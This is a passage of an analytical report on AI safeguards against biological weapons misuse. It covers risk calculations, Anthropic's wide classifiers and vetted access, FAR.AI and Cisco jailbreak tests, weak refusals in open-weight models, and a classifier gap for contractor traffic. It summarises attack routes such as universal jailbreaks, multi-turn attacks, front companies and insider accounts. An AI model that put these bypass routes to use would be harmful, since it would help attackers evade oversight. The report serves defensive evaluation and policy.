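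His objection has some historical support. Righetti lists past biological weapons programmes in the Soviet Union, the United States, South Africa and Iraq, as well as a 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union. But anthrax is a known agent, so these cases are weaker evidence about a group's chance of designing something new and far more destructive.

The number of groups and their willingness to try are probably the least reliable inputs. If half of the ten groups made an attempt, and the other inputs stayed at the top of Anthropic's ranges, the chance would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10 per decade. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent may also understate the risk, because groups with the best chance of success have the most reason to try, and AI could increase both their confidence and their ability.

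### Varying one input at a time

A single example, limited to the science graduates in Righetti's calculation, makes the uncertainties easier to compare. It adds p, the chance of sustained help, and Δ, which here is the rise in laboratory success for those who get that help. The middle case uses Righetti's figures for today, with invented values of 10% for p and one percentage point for Δ. The chance of success at the remaining steps stays at 26%.

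20 million × 0.03 per million × 10% × 1% × 26% × 20% × 2.5 million ≈ 78 deaths a year

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added deaths per year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduates who could afford it | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million | 39 to 156 |
| Share who try each year, per million | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 26 to 2,600 |
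| Chance of sustained help (p) | 1% | 10% | 100% | 8 to 780 |
| Rise in laboratory success (Δ) | 0 points | 1 point | 10 points | 0 to 780 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10% | 20% | 40% | 39 to 156 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million | 3 to 312 |

The ranges for the first, fifth and sixth inputs come from Righetti, and the range for the share who try comes from his panel of superforecasters. The ranges for p and Δ are illustrative. The high value for Δ is the gain in Righetti's AI scenario, and the low value reflects the laboratory trial, which could not rule out a gain of zero.

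The share who try matters most in this example, because its high value is 33 times its middle value. It is also the input developers are least able to measure. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they rarely publish it. The uncertainty about p is just as wide in relative terms, and is the one red-teaming can narrow. Δ is the only input in the table whose low value is zero.

Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several change together. Righetti found that raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% gave fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year, and raising the share who make an attempt to one per million gave fewer than 33,000. Both changes together gave more than 100,000. The combination is plausible because people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do. For the same reason, a widely reported jailbreak could raise both p and the number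 of attempts.

### Acting when uplift is unproven

Critics can fairly say that nobody has shown Δ is large. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on how AI could increase biological risk, found the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and openness. The laboratory trial since then found no clear effect. On this view, developers are restricting useful science to prevent a harm that may not exist.

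But an unproven gain is not the same as no gain. In the example above, safeguards that reduce p from 100% to 10% prevent 702 expected deaths a year if Δ is one point. At Righetti's value per life, that is worth about $6.1 billion. If there is only a 10% chance that Δ is one point and a 90% chance that it is zero, the same safeguards are still worth about $610 million a year. A simple rule gives the point at which they pay for themselves:

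required chance that the uplift is real = cost of the safeguards ÷ benefit if it is real

If the safeguards cost $300 million a year, including the research they delay, they are justified when the chance of real uplift is at least about 5%. The cost is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer need not wait for proof, since an inconclusive trial may leave that chance well above 5%. Waiting also risks an epidemic that nobody can undo, while a developer can later switch off a classifier that turns out to be unnecessary.

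One objection is that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction. Someone could claim that an ordinary biology textbook has a one in ten million chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a billion people. That works out to 100 expected deaths a year, which would be enough to support banning the textbook if nobody counted what students and doctors gain from it. No evidence could show whether the true chance was one in ten million or one in ten billion. If weak evidence is always treated as a reason for caution, hardly any study could count against a restriction.

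This is a serious objection to arguments that rely on a tiny, invented probability and an enormous harm. It has less force when the probability rests on steps that people can investigate separately. Forecasters lowered their estimates slightly after the laboratory trial, so evidence of low uplift can change the estimated risk. A fair calculation must also include the deaths that a restriction might cause by delaying medical research. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Righetti argues that even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year have to compete with other public health priorities. He favours targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

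The case for tighter safeguards weakens as p falls. In the example, if the uplift is real, reducing p from 100% to 10% prevents 702 expected deaths a year, going from 10% to 1% prevents another 70, and going from 1% to 0.1% prevents only seven more. Each step is also likely to block more legitimate work than the one before, so the first can be worthwhile even if the third is not.

Novel weapons make this limit much harder to find. When an attack might kill 200 million people, even a very small reduction in its probability can outweigh a large loss to research. Anthropic's low and high estimates differ by a factor of 400, so the choice of estimate can determine whether a restriction looks worthwhile. Better red-teaming would not settle that disagreement, because most of it is about which groups would attempt an attack and whether they could succeed.

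## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: wide blocking and vetted access

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers mainly targeted novices, but its estimates for novel weapons concern well-resourced groups, which can use advanced help that a beginner could not. Anthropic thought the model it released in June 2026 could give these groups such help, so the public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra classifiers covering most of biology. Vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those classifiers removed.

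Anthropic removes only the restrictions that affect each vetted user's work. It lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for the earliest Mythos 5 customers, who were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for selected biologists while keeping the cybersecurity restrictions in place.

The September 2026 versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, follow the same plan. Anthropic concluded, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version, which also has a Fable counterpart.

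### What Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic still runs its earlier, narrow classifiers for biological weapons on Fable 5, but it was no longer certain they were enough. Its launch post cites worry about well-resourced groups and the models' growing skill at real scientific tasks. Anthropic therefore added classifiers that caught most requests about biology and chemistry.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August), and the app tells the user about the switch. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal by default, along with the category of the reason, although developers can turn on the same fallback. Recent Opus models also have the narrow weapons filter, which should still block a plainly dangerous question.

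Telling users about the switch is fair to honest users, but it also shows attackers which wording set off the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum raised a similar worry about outright refusals.

Anthropic narrowed the block in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, the classifier caught clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests (those that could serve medicine or a weapon) and a wide safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic shrank the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from specialists and retraining it. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through, as does more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

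### Novices and skilled teams

A narrow filter works best against people who have to ask about weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice and a skilled team each need 100 answers for their projects. Sixty of the novice's are plainly about weapons, but only five of the team's are, because the team mostly wants help with ordinary advanced biology. A narrow filter that catches 90% of weapons questions would block 54 of the novice's answers and four or five of the team's. A wide filter that catches 90% of all their questions would block 90 answers for each.

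Wide blocking also withholds 90% of the answers from honest biologists, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to use this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

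The wide block makes sense only if skilled people gain a lot from the model, and the evidence that they do comes from plans on paper. In tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more scientific expertise got better work out of it. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outscored all three pairs with one. When Anthropic set the same task for five pairs using Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The groups were too small to show who does better, but both results suggest that a trained biologist can use the model to work well outside their own field.

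Specialists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 were less impressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biologists gave its help a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and one chemist gave it 0. Steph Guerra of RAND points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can fully test such plans without building a weapon.

The classifiers may make little difference against the most capable attackers. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights, though it does not think such states are making this a priority. The wide block is therefore most useful against groups with trained staff but no means of breaking into Anthropic. Several biosecurity specialists gave The Irish Times the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed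 13 people with sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995.

### How far behind the weaker model is

In the apps, blocked users still get an answer from Opus, so the wide block removes only the help Fable could give beyond what Opus can. The two models' scores are close on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports 55% for Opus 5, 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1, all more than double the experts' average. The test is mainly relevant to known viruses, so the gap may be wider in the kind of research that worries Anthropic most.

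The capability gap between the Opus and Mythos models may not stay wide. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reports 82.6% for Opus 5.5, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so ordinary users may get weaker results. As the Opus models improve, Anthropic has to restrict them more tightly or accept that its fallback model will provide more help with dangerous work.

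### What the block costs

In Anthropic's early count, Fable 5's new classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's previous system refused about 0.05% of queries, but the two figures are hard to compare because a session can contain many queries and the 5% includes cybersecurity. Neither average is much use to a working biologist, since most of their research questions fall within the blocked topics.

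Anthropic says its August rewrite cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. If the new classifier is right about what is harmless, roughly six in seven of the biology requests that Fable 5 passed to Opus at launch did not need blocking. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a smaller improvement. Anthropic does not say what share of harmless biology questions it still blocks or how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses. It says only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous requests.

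Research biologists gained little from the change. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but limits researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. They could be losing a lot, because Anthropic says its own protein designers did parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5. But this is the company's estimate of its own product, and it covers only some steps of a long process.

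Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reportedly ran into blocks while working on a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The outbreak had already reached a cruise ship by 9 May (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*), and officials were closing their response on 24 June (CDC, 2026, *Transcript*). This is doubtful evidence about Fable 5, which was available for only about three days between those dates. The researchers may have been using an earlier model, in which case even a narrow filter got in the way of public health work. Vetted access is also hard to use in an outbreak, which can end before a new applicant is approved, so health agencies would need to arrange access in advance.

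OpenAI appears less willing than Anthropic to refuse biology questions. It told The Irish Times that it trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests". GPT-6 Astra answered about 71% of the questions on the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier. Fable 5 would probably have passed many of them to Opus. Still, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some scientists.

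### Who gets the less restricted model

Biologists can apply for access to Mythos-class models through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Accepted applicants get safeguards designed for professional research, and the model's other restrictions stay in place. By September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, but it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so biologists in other countries had to use Opus, whatever their credentials. The company says it is working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners.

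Anthropic checked an organisation's security and record before exempting it from earlier classifiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists more detailed requirements. OpenAI must be able to verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the proposed users, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's special access programme is open only to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls. Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities. Such requirements favour large institutions, which have compliance staff and track records, over new companies and independent researchers.

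Even a simple fact about a user can be hard to check. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the issue seems to have been a possible jailbreak, though Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a universal one. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. It therefore shut out every user until the government lifted the controls 18 days later. Vetting programmes have an easier task because they can finish their checks before giving anyone access.

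### What vetting does to the remaining risk

Classifiers screen text for dangerous content, while vetting checks a person's identity and whether their employer has a good reason to want the model. The two tend to fail against different attacks, because a jailbreak prompt that gets past a classifier does not help someone fake a university post. For an approved user, however, vetting replaces part of the classifiers' protection instead of adding to it.

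An attacker can therefore look for an account instead of a jailbreak. They might set up a front company, steal a scientist's login or already work in an approved laboratory. An approved account is more useful than most jailbreaks because the answers are complete, the user doesn't have to search for prompts that work, and access may last until somebody notices. In the formula for residual risk, p is close to 100% for anyone with an approved account. If an institution applies on behalf of its staff, the developer also has to rely on how well the institution knows them.

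Identity checks don't stop insiders, because insiders give their true identities. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Such people are very rare. Righetti estimates that each year 0.3 per million biologists with a laboratory PhD would try to cause an epidemic. At that rate, 10,000 approved biologists would make about one attempt every 330 years.

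That risk still matters. If the model doubled those biologists' chance of laboratory success, as in Righetti's AI scenario, his other inputs would give about 200 more expected deaths a year. Giving the model to all 150,000 such biologists would add about 3,000 a year. The estimate of 200 may be too low, because anyone planning an attack has an extra reason to apply for access.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that drug companies already have protocols for staff who handle dangerous material, and that AI developers can build on them. Giving a better chatbot to someone whose employer already trusts them with a live pathogen may well add little risk. The argument is weaker for design work, because physical security such as a locked freezer does not stop an employee from taking a design home.

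Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse by approved users, including attacks spread over many requests. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which business customers store the records themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects trade secrets, and a good employer may understand its scientists' work better than Anthropic does. But a front company would be reviewing itself, and a reviewer may be slow to suspect a colleague. Automated checks still run on the stored conversations.

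The harm from a vetting mistake depends partly on the weaker model that everyone else uses. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 skilled attackers. One unit is the full help that the unrestricted model would give one attacker. With only the narrow filter, all 100 get one unit each. With the wide block, five find a jailbreak that gives answers half as useful, and the rest use Opus. Vetted access lets another two get an approved account. Each attacker uses the best help available to them.

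| Safeguards | Opus gives no help | Opus gives 30% of full help | Opus gives 80% of full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wide block | 2.5 | 31 | 80 |
| Wide block and vetted access | 4.5 | 32.4 | 80.4 |

If Opus is useless to an attacker, two wrongly approved accounts nearly double the help that gets through, but the total is still less than 5% of what it was with the narrow filter. In that case, strict vetting is well worth the effort. If Opus gives 80% of the help, the wide block removes only a fifth of the help, and two bad accounts make almost no difference. Anthropic could then admit many more biologists at little extra risk.

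## Differences between developers, and models without safeguards

When Fable 5 passes a biology question to a weaker Opus model, an attacker can get at least as much help as that model gives. Someone whom Claude refuses can also try Gemini, Grok or a model running on their own computer. Anthropic does not control those models, and they may give more help, so the value of one developer's safeguards depends partly on other developers' safeguards.

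### When an attacker can switch

The benefit of guarding one model depends on a difference:

marginal effect = help from the guarded model − help from the best model that is easier to misuse

The first term is the help a person would get from the guarded model if its safeguards were off, and the second is the help they can get by switching to a less guarded model. If the less guarded model is just as useful, the marginal effect of the safeguards is zero.

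In an example with invented numbers, 20 people a year seek sustained help with a weapon that would kill 10,000 people. Help from the guarded model would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. A classifier stops 18 of them, and all 18 then switch to a model that is easier to get help from.

| Gain from the easier model | Expected deaths without the classifier | Expected deaths with it | Deaths prevented |
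|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 points | 2,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 0.9 points | 2,000 | 1,820 | 180 |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The classifier is equally good in every row and would get the same results in red-teaming. Only the other company's model differs.

Some real attackers would give up after a refusal or not know which model to try next, so the classifier would prevent more harm than the table suggests. Others might split a project, asking the guarded model the innocent-looking questions and the easier model the rest, which could get them more help than the easier model gives alone.

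Judging a developer's safeguard only by the harm it prevents on its own can also make a worthwhile safeguard look useless. Suppose there are three equally capable models, and only the first has a classifier. If one of the other two companies adds a classifier, attackers can use the remaining unprotected model, so the harm doesn't fall. If both companies add one, most of the harm disappears. While neither has one, each can truthfully claim that adding its own would make no difference. This is a good reason to want a minimum standard that applies to every developer.

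### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, compared models from four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 common techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software combined the techniques at random to make 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team sent the jailbreaks to each model through the interface that developers sell to programmers, so the test included the developers' own defences.

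The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each area had 72 requests, half technically specific and half more general but plainly malicious. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it produced usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in any one area. To save money, the team first screened each jailbreak on small samples and ran only the most successful on the full set.

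| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. The team could calculate only a minimum cost for the last two models, and it says that costs differ more than a hundredfold across the models. Experience makes it much easier to find a universal jailbreak. About 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a similarly skilled person would need only one or two attempts on average.

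A jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks would count toward these figures, so they don't measure the price of help with biological weapons. Results for biology can be quite different. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model did no better, and sometimes did worse.

The zero for biology may also understate how many jailbreaks worked. When people on the team checked the automatic grading, they found that it had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% pass mark. Ten jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, but others may have worked well and still failed the test. For cyberattacks, the grading missed only about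 11%.

Some attacks may still jailbreak Claude and GPT despite the zeros. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations of these techniques work, but that limit does not apply to other attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which it considers particularly effective against the best-defended models but much more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's defences, which is consistent with FAR.AI's results.

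Fable 5's result is also weak evidence about the value of its wide biology block. FAR.AI tested the model before Anthropic narrowed the block in August and found no universal jailbreak. But it also found none for GPT-5.5 or for Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the narrow weapons filter. The attacks were too weak to show any difference between the four models.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or would help anyone in a laboratory. They cite newer research suggesting that the loss of quality Anthropic had reported in jailbroken answers disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, developers can no longer count on poor answers to limit the harm, and any argument that a model is safe has to depend more on a low p.

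FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard, under which developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds it tested works reliably for weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends defences including separate filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations. Several developers already use such measures and have described them publicly. A model that meets the standard may still be unsafe, but one that fails it has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods.

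Meeting the standard may take time, however. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

### Cisco's two results

In July 2026, several news sites reported that the technology company Cisco had got past the biological weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. The 88% almost certainly comes from a different test, although the headline presents it as a result about biological weapons.

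The percentages match a report that Cisco published in May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models (those available only through the developer or its partners) with 6,986 attacks, each spread over several turns. The subjects included murder, bomb threats and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. They give no separate success rate for biology. For most subjects they made only about five attacks on each model, which would be too few for a reliable rate anyway. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

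The success rate was lowest for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 8%, and between 11% and 16% for the five Claude models. It was 25% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on cut Grok's rate to 43%. Claude and GPT also did better than Gemini and Grok in FAR.AI's tests, which used different model versions, subjects and attacks, so the gap between developers is more likely to be real.

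Tests that use only one prompt can miss much of this gap. GPT-5.4 failed on 3% of single prompts, about as rarely as the Claude models, but on 25% of the longer attacks. The Amazon models did better in longer conversations than on single prompts. Cisco sells a product for protecting AI systems and mentions it in its summary of the study, so it has an interest in showing that models need extra protection. That interest is a weaker explanation for the large differences between models.

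Conley and Chang say they measured the underlying models, not finished products with content filters. Their success rates are therefore mainly evidence about refusal training. Anthropic's weapons classifiers do not cover hate speech or bomb threats, so failures on those subjects could not show whether the classifiers work.

The finding about five turns does concern biological weapons, but neither The Next Web nor Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports which model versions Cisco tested, whether classifiers were running, or how many questions the models answered. Both quote Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, as saying that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

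Anthropic's results are compatible with that claim, because they concern sustained help, which is much harder to get than a single answer. Conley and Chang's attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 16% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance, someone who made ten attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The same person would have almost no chance of getting answers to 54 of FAR.AI's 72 requests in one area, the number needed for an attack to count as universal.

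Cisco's finding matters more for a skilled person who lacks only one fact. If the classifiers were running and the answers were correct, such a person might get that fact in five turns.

### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI and Cisco tested models that run on computers controlled by a company, which can add filters, keep records and close accounts. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run this "open-weight" model privately. No classifier checks the conversation unless the user installs one, nobody reviews the records, and there is no account to ban. The developer cannot fix a copy somebody has already downloaded, and the user can retrain it to refuse less.

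Refusal training is then the main safeguard left, and it can be very weak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but on up to 99.4% once the team had bypassed its safeguards. Testing only direct requests would have made the model look extremely safe.

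In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, also got past the refusals of two earlier Kimi models and found that they would discuss biological weapons. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* describes Kimi as open-weight and reports that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings.

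FAR.AI's methods also suggest that open models readily comply with harmful requests. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard, along with sample answers. It chose open-weight models to rate the requests because closed ones often refused. The raters included open-weight models from two American companies, one from OpenAI and one from Google. This doesn't show that the sample answers were correct.

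The second term in the subtraction therefore depends on how capable the open models are in biology. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that held for biology, the open models of October 2026 would match the closed models of June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and treated it as having reached CB-1. But the lag in a particular subject can differ greatly from the average, and a model that does well on general tests may not be as good at virology.

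Even if open models are a full year behind in biology, they have surpassed OpenAI's o3, one of the models used in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. So a novice can probably get help at least as good as o3's without facing any classifier, though the trial left it uncertain how much such help benefits novices.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Someone without it would have to rent computing power or use a hosting company, and some of these providers may keep records or apply their own filters. This gives defenders another chance to notice misuse, but it depends on companies that may have no specialists in biological weapons.

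Removing dangerous texts from the training data is one safeguard that still works after someone downloads the model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes a test of this by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained versions of an open model on data without certain biological information, replacing the most dangerous material with safe stand-ins. This protection was harder to remove than ordinary safeguards and did not noticeably reduce the models' overall performance.

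This is encouraging, but filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it before publishing the model. A user might also be able to supply the missing information by giving the model scientific papers. Filtering is probably most useful against novices, who would not know which papers to look for.

### What a delay is worth

People draw two opposite conclusions from the short lag between closed and open models. One is that safeguards on closed models only delay attackers. If an open model offers the same help four months later, every classifier gives only temporary protection, while also blocking some scientists' work. On this view, governments would do better to focus on DNA screening, vaccines and outbreak detection, which work regardless of which model an attacker used.

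The other conclusion is that a delay matters for the most capable models, because they may be able to give help that no earlier model could, and nobody yet knows how dangerous that help is. The delay gives developers a chance to find out before they or their competitors release the weights of a similar model. If tests show that the help is dangerous, companies can still decide not to release the weights, which nobody can recall once they are public.

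The value of a delay depends on how fast the danger grows. Suppose that all closed models had perfect safeguards and that open models were always four months behind. Attackers would then always face the risk level of four months earlier:

share of added risk prevented = 1 − 2^(−4/T)

T is the number of months it takes for the risk that AI adds to double. If it doubles every four months, the safeguards halve the risk at any given moment. If it doubles every year, they prevent about 21% of it, or 11% if it doubles every two years. If attackers have already gotten all the help they can use from models, the safeguards prevent none of the risk.

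A short delay can still save many lives when a new ability arrives suddenly. Righetti estimates that AI without safeguards adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If all of that increase came with a single new generation of models, keeping attackers from using those models for four months would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths. Defences built during those months would prevent more, although four months is too short to pass most laws or develop most vaccines.

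The argument that safeguards only buy time is stronger for known viruses and less skilled attackers. Opus 5 nearly matched the Mythos models on virology questions, so weaker models can probably supply much of the relevant knowledge. A newer model also may not remove a novice's difficulties in the laboratory.

Strict safeguards on the most capable models make more sense for novel weapons if only the newest models can stand in for world-leading specialists, because an open model that is four months behind would then be a poor substitute. But the safeguards would have to cover every closed model at that level. An attacker refused by Claude has no reason to wait four months for an open model if another company's equally capable model costs a few hundred dollars to jailbreak.

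### Proposals for comparable reporting

Either term of the subtraction is hard to work out from what developers publish now, because each company chooses its own tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for changing this. Developers would report results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless questions. The rate of blocked harmless questions is essential because a system can do well in red-teaming and still be too strict to sell, as Anthropic's first classifier prototype was.

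Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only how easy the bypass is. The comparison needs both measures because a $58 jailbreak that ruins the model's answers may matter less than a $5,000 one that leaves them intact.

GovAI wants a separate report for each major way of using a model. This would help with cases like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with very different restrictions. Separate reports would also keep readers from mistaking Cisco's 88% for the failure rate of a finished product.

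Two further recommendations are that developers explain how their safeguards get stricter as a model becomes more helpful within the same capability level, and how they respond to new findings. OpenAI has rated both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 family as High for biological and chemical risk, so the label alone does not show whether the risk grew between them. The last two recommendations are to give vetted researchers access to more capable models, and to add other oversight where that access loosens the restrictions.

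Publishing such results carries a risk, because attackers can use a ranking to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI tried to limit this risk by withholding details of the jailbreaks and sending developers the full results before publication. The added risk is probably small where a determined person could find the weak models for a few hundred dollars anyway. The benefit of publishing is that customers and governments can put pressure on the developers that do worst.

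GovAI accepts that its recommendations leave gaps. Most current tests cover the model and its filters but not identity checks or later monitoring. GovAI therefore outlines a way to assess every layer and combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a product is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. How the results are combined will matter a great deal, because a model with excellent classifiers and weak identity checks might get a good average score even though an attacker who can obtain a vetted account would never face the classifiers.

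## Eleven months of contractor traffic without classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting accidentally turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers for all traffic from about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse but still raised its estimate of the risk.

### How the classifiers came to be off

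Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. Most of these people work for outside vendors and reach the models through separate "human feedback" platforms. According to The Next Web, they had about 133 million exchanges with the models during the eleven months without classifiers. The vast majority could converse about as freely as ordinary chatbot users, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

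Traffic from these platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so nothing suspicious reached the people or software that review such exchanges. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them. The gap began when Anthropic released its first model with these classifiers, so the contractors' traffic had never had this protection.

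The models presumably still had their refusal training, but that had stopped very few of the testers' prompts in Anthropic's first red-teaming programme.

Anthropic also deliberately turns classifiers off for some customers after checking who they are. Its October 2024 plan called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning that it makes up for the missing safeguard. The contractors had no equivalent check. Their vendors vetted them, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 actor, the less sophisticated of the two kinds of attacker in its policy. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer. There were also five times as many contractors as users covered by the largest exemption Anthropic had described in February, which was for up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company.

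### What the review found

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms during the gap and look for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. The remaining 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have been useful for either research or building a weapon, but no clearly concerning misuse.

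The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this review. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so the job would be excellent cover for someone who wanted the answers, and Anthropic itself named it as a way an attacker could get access. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, they read only 8% of them. Even if 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none. Reading all 378 might not have revealed the misuse either, because an attacker's questions could look just like a colleague's.

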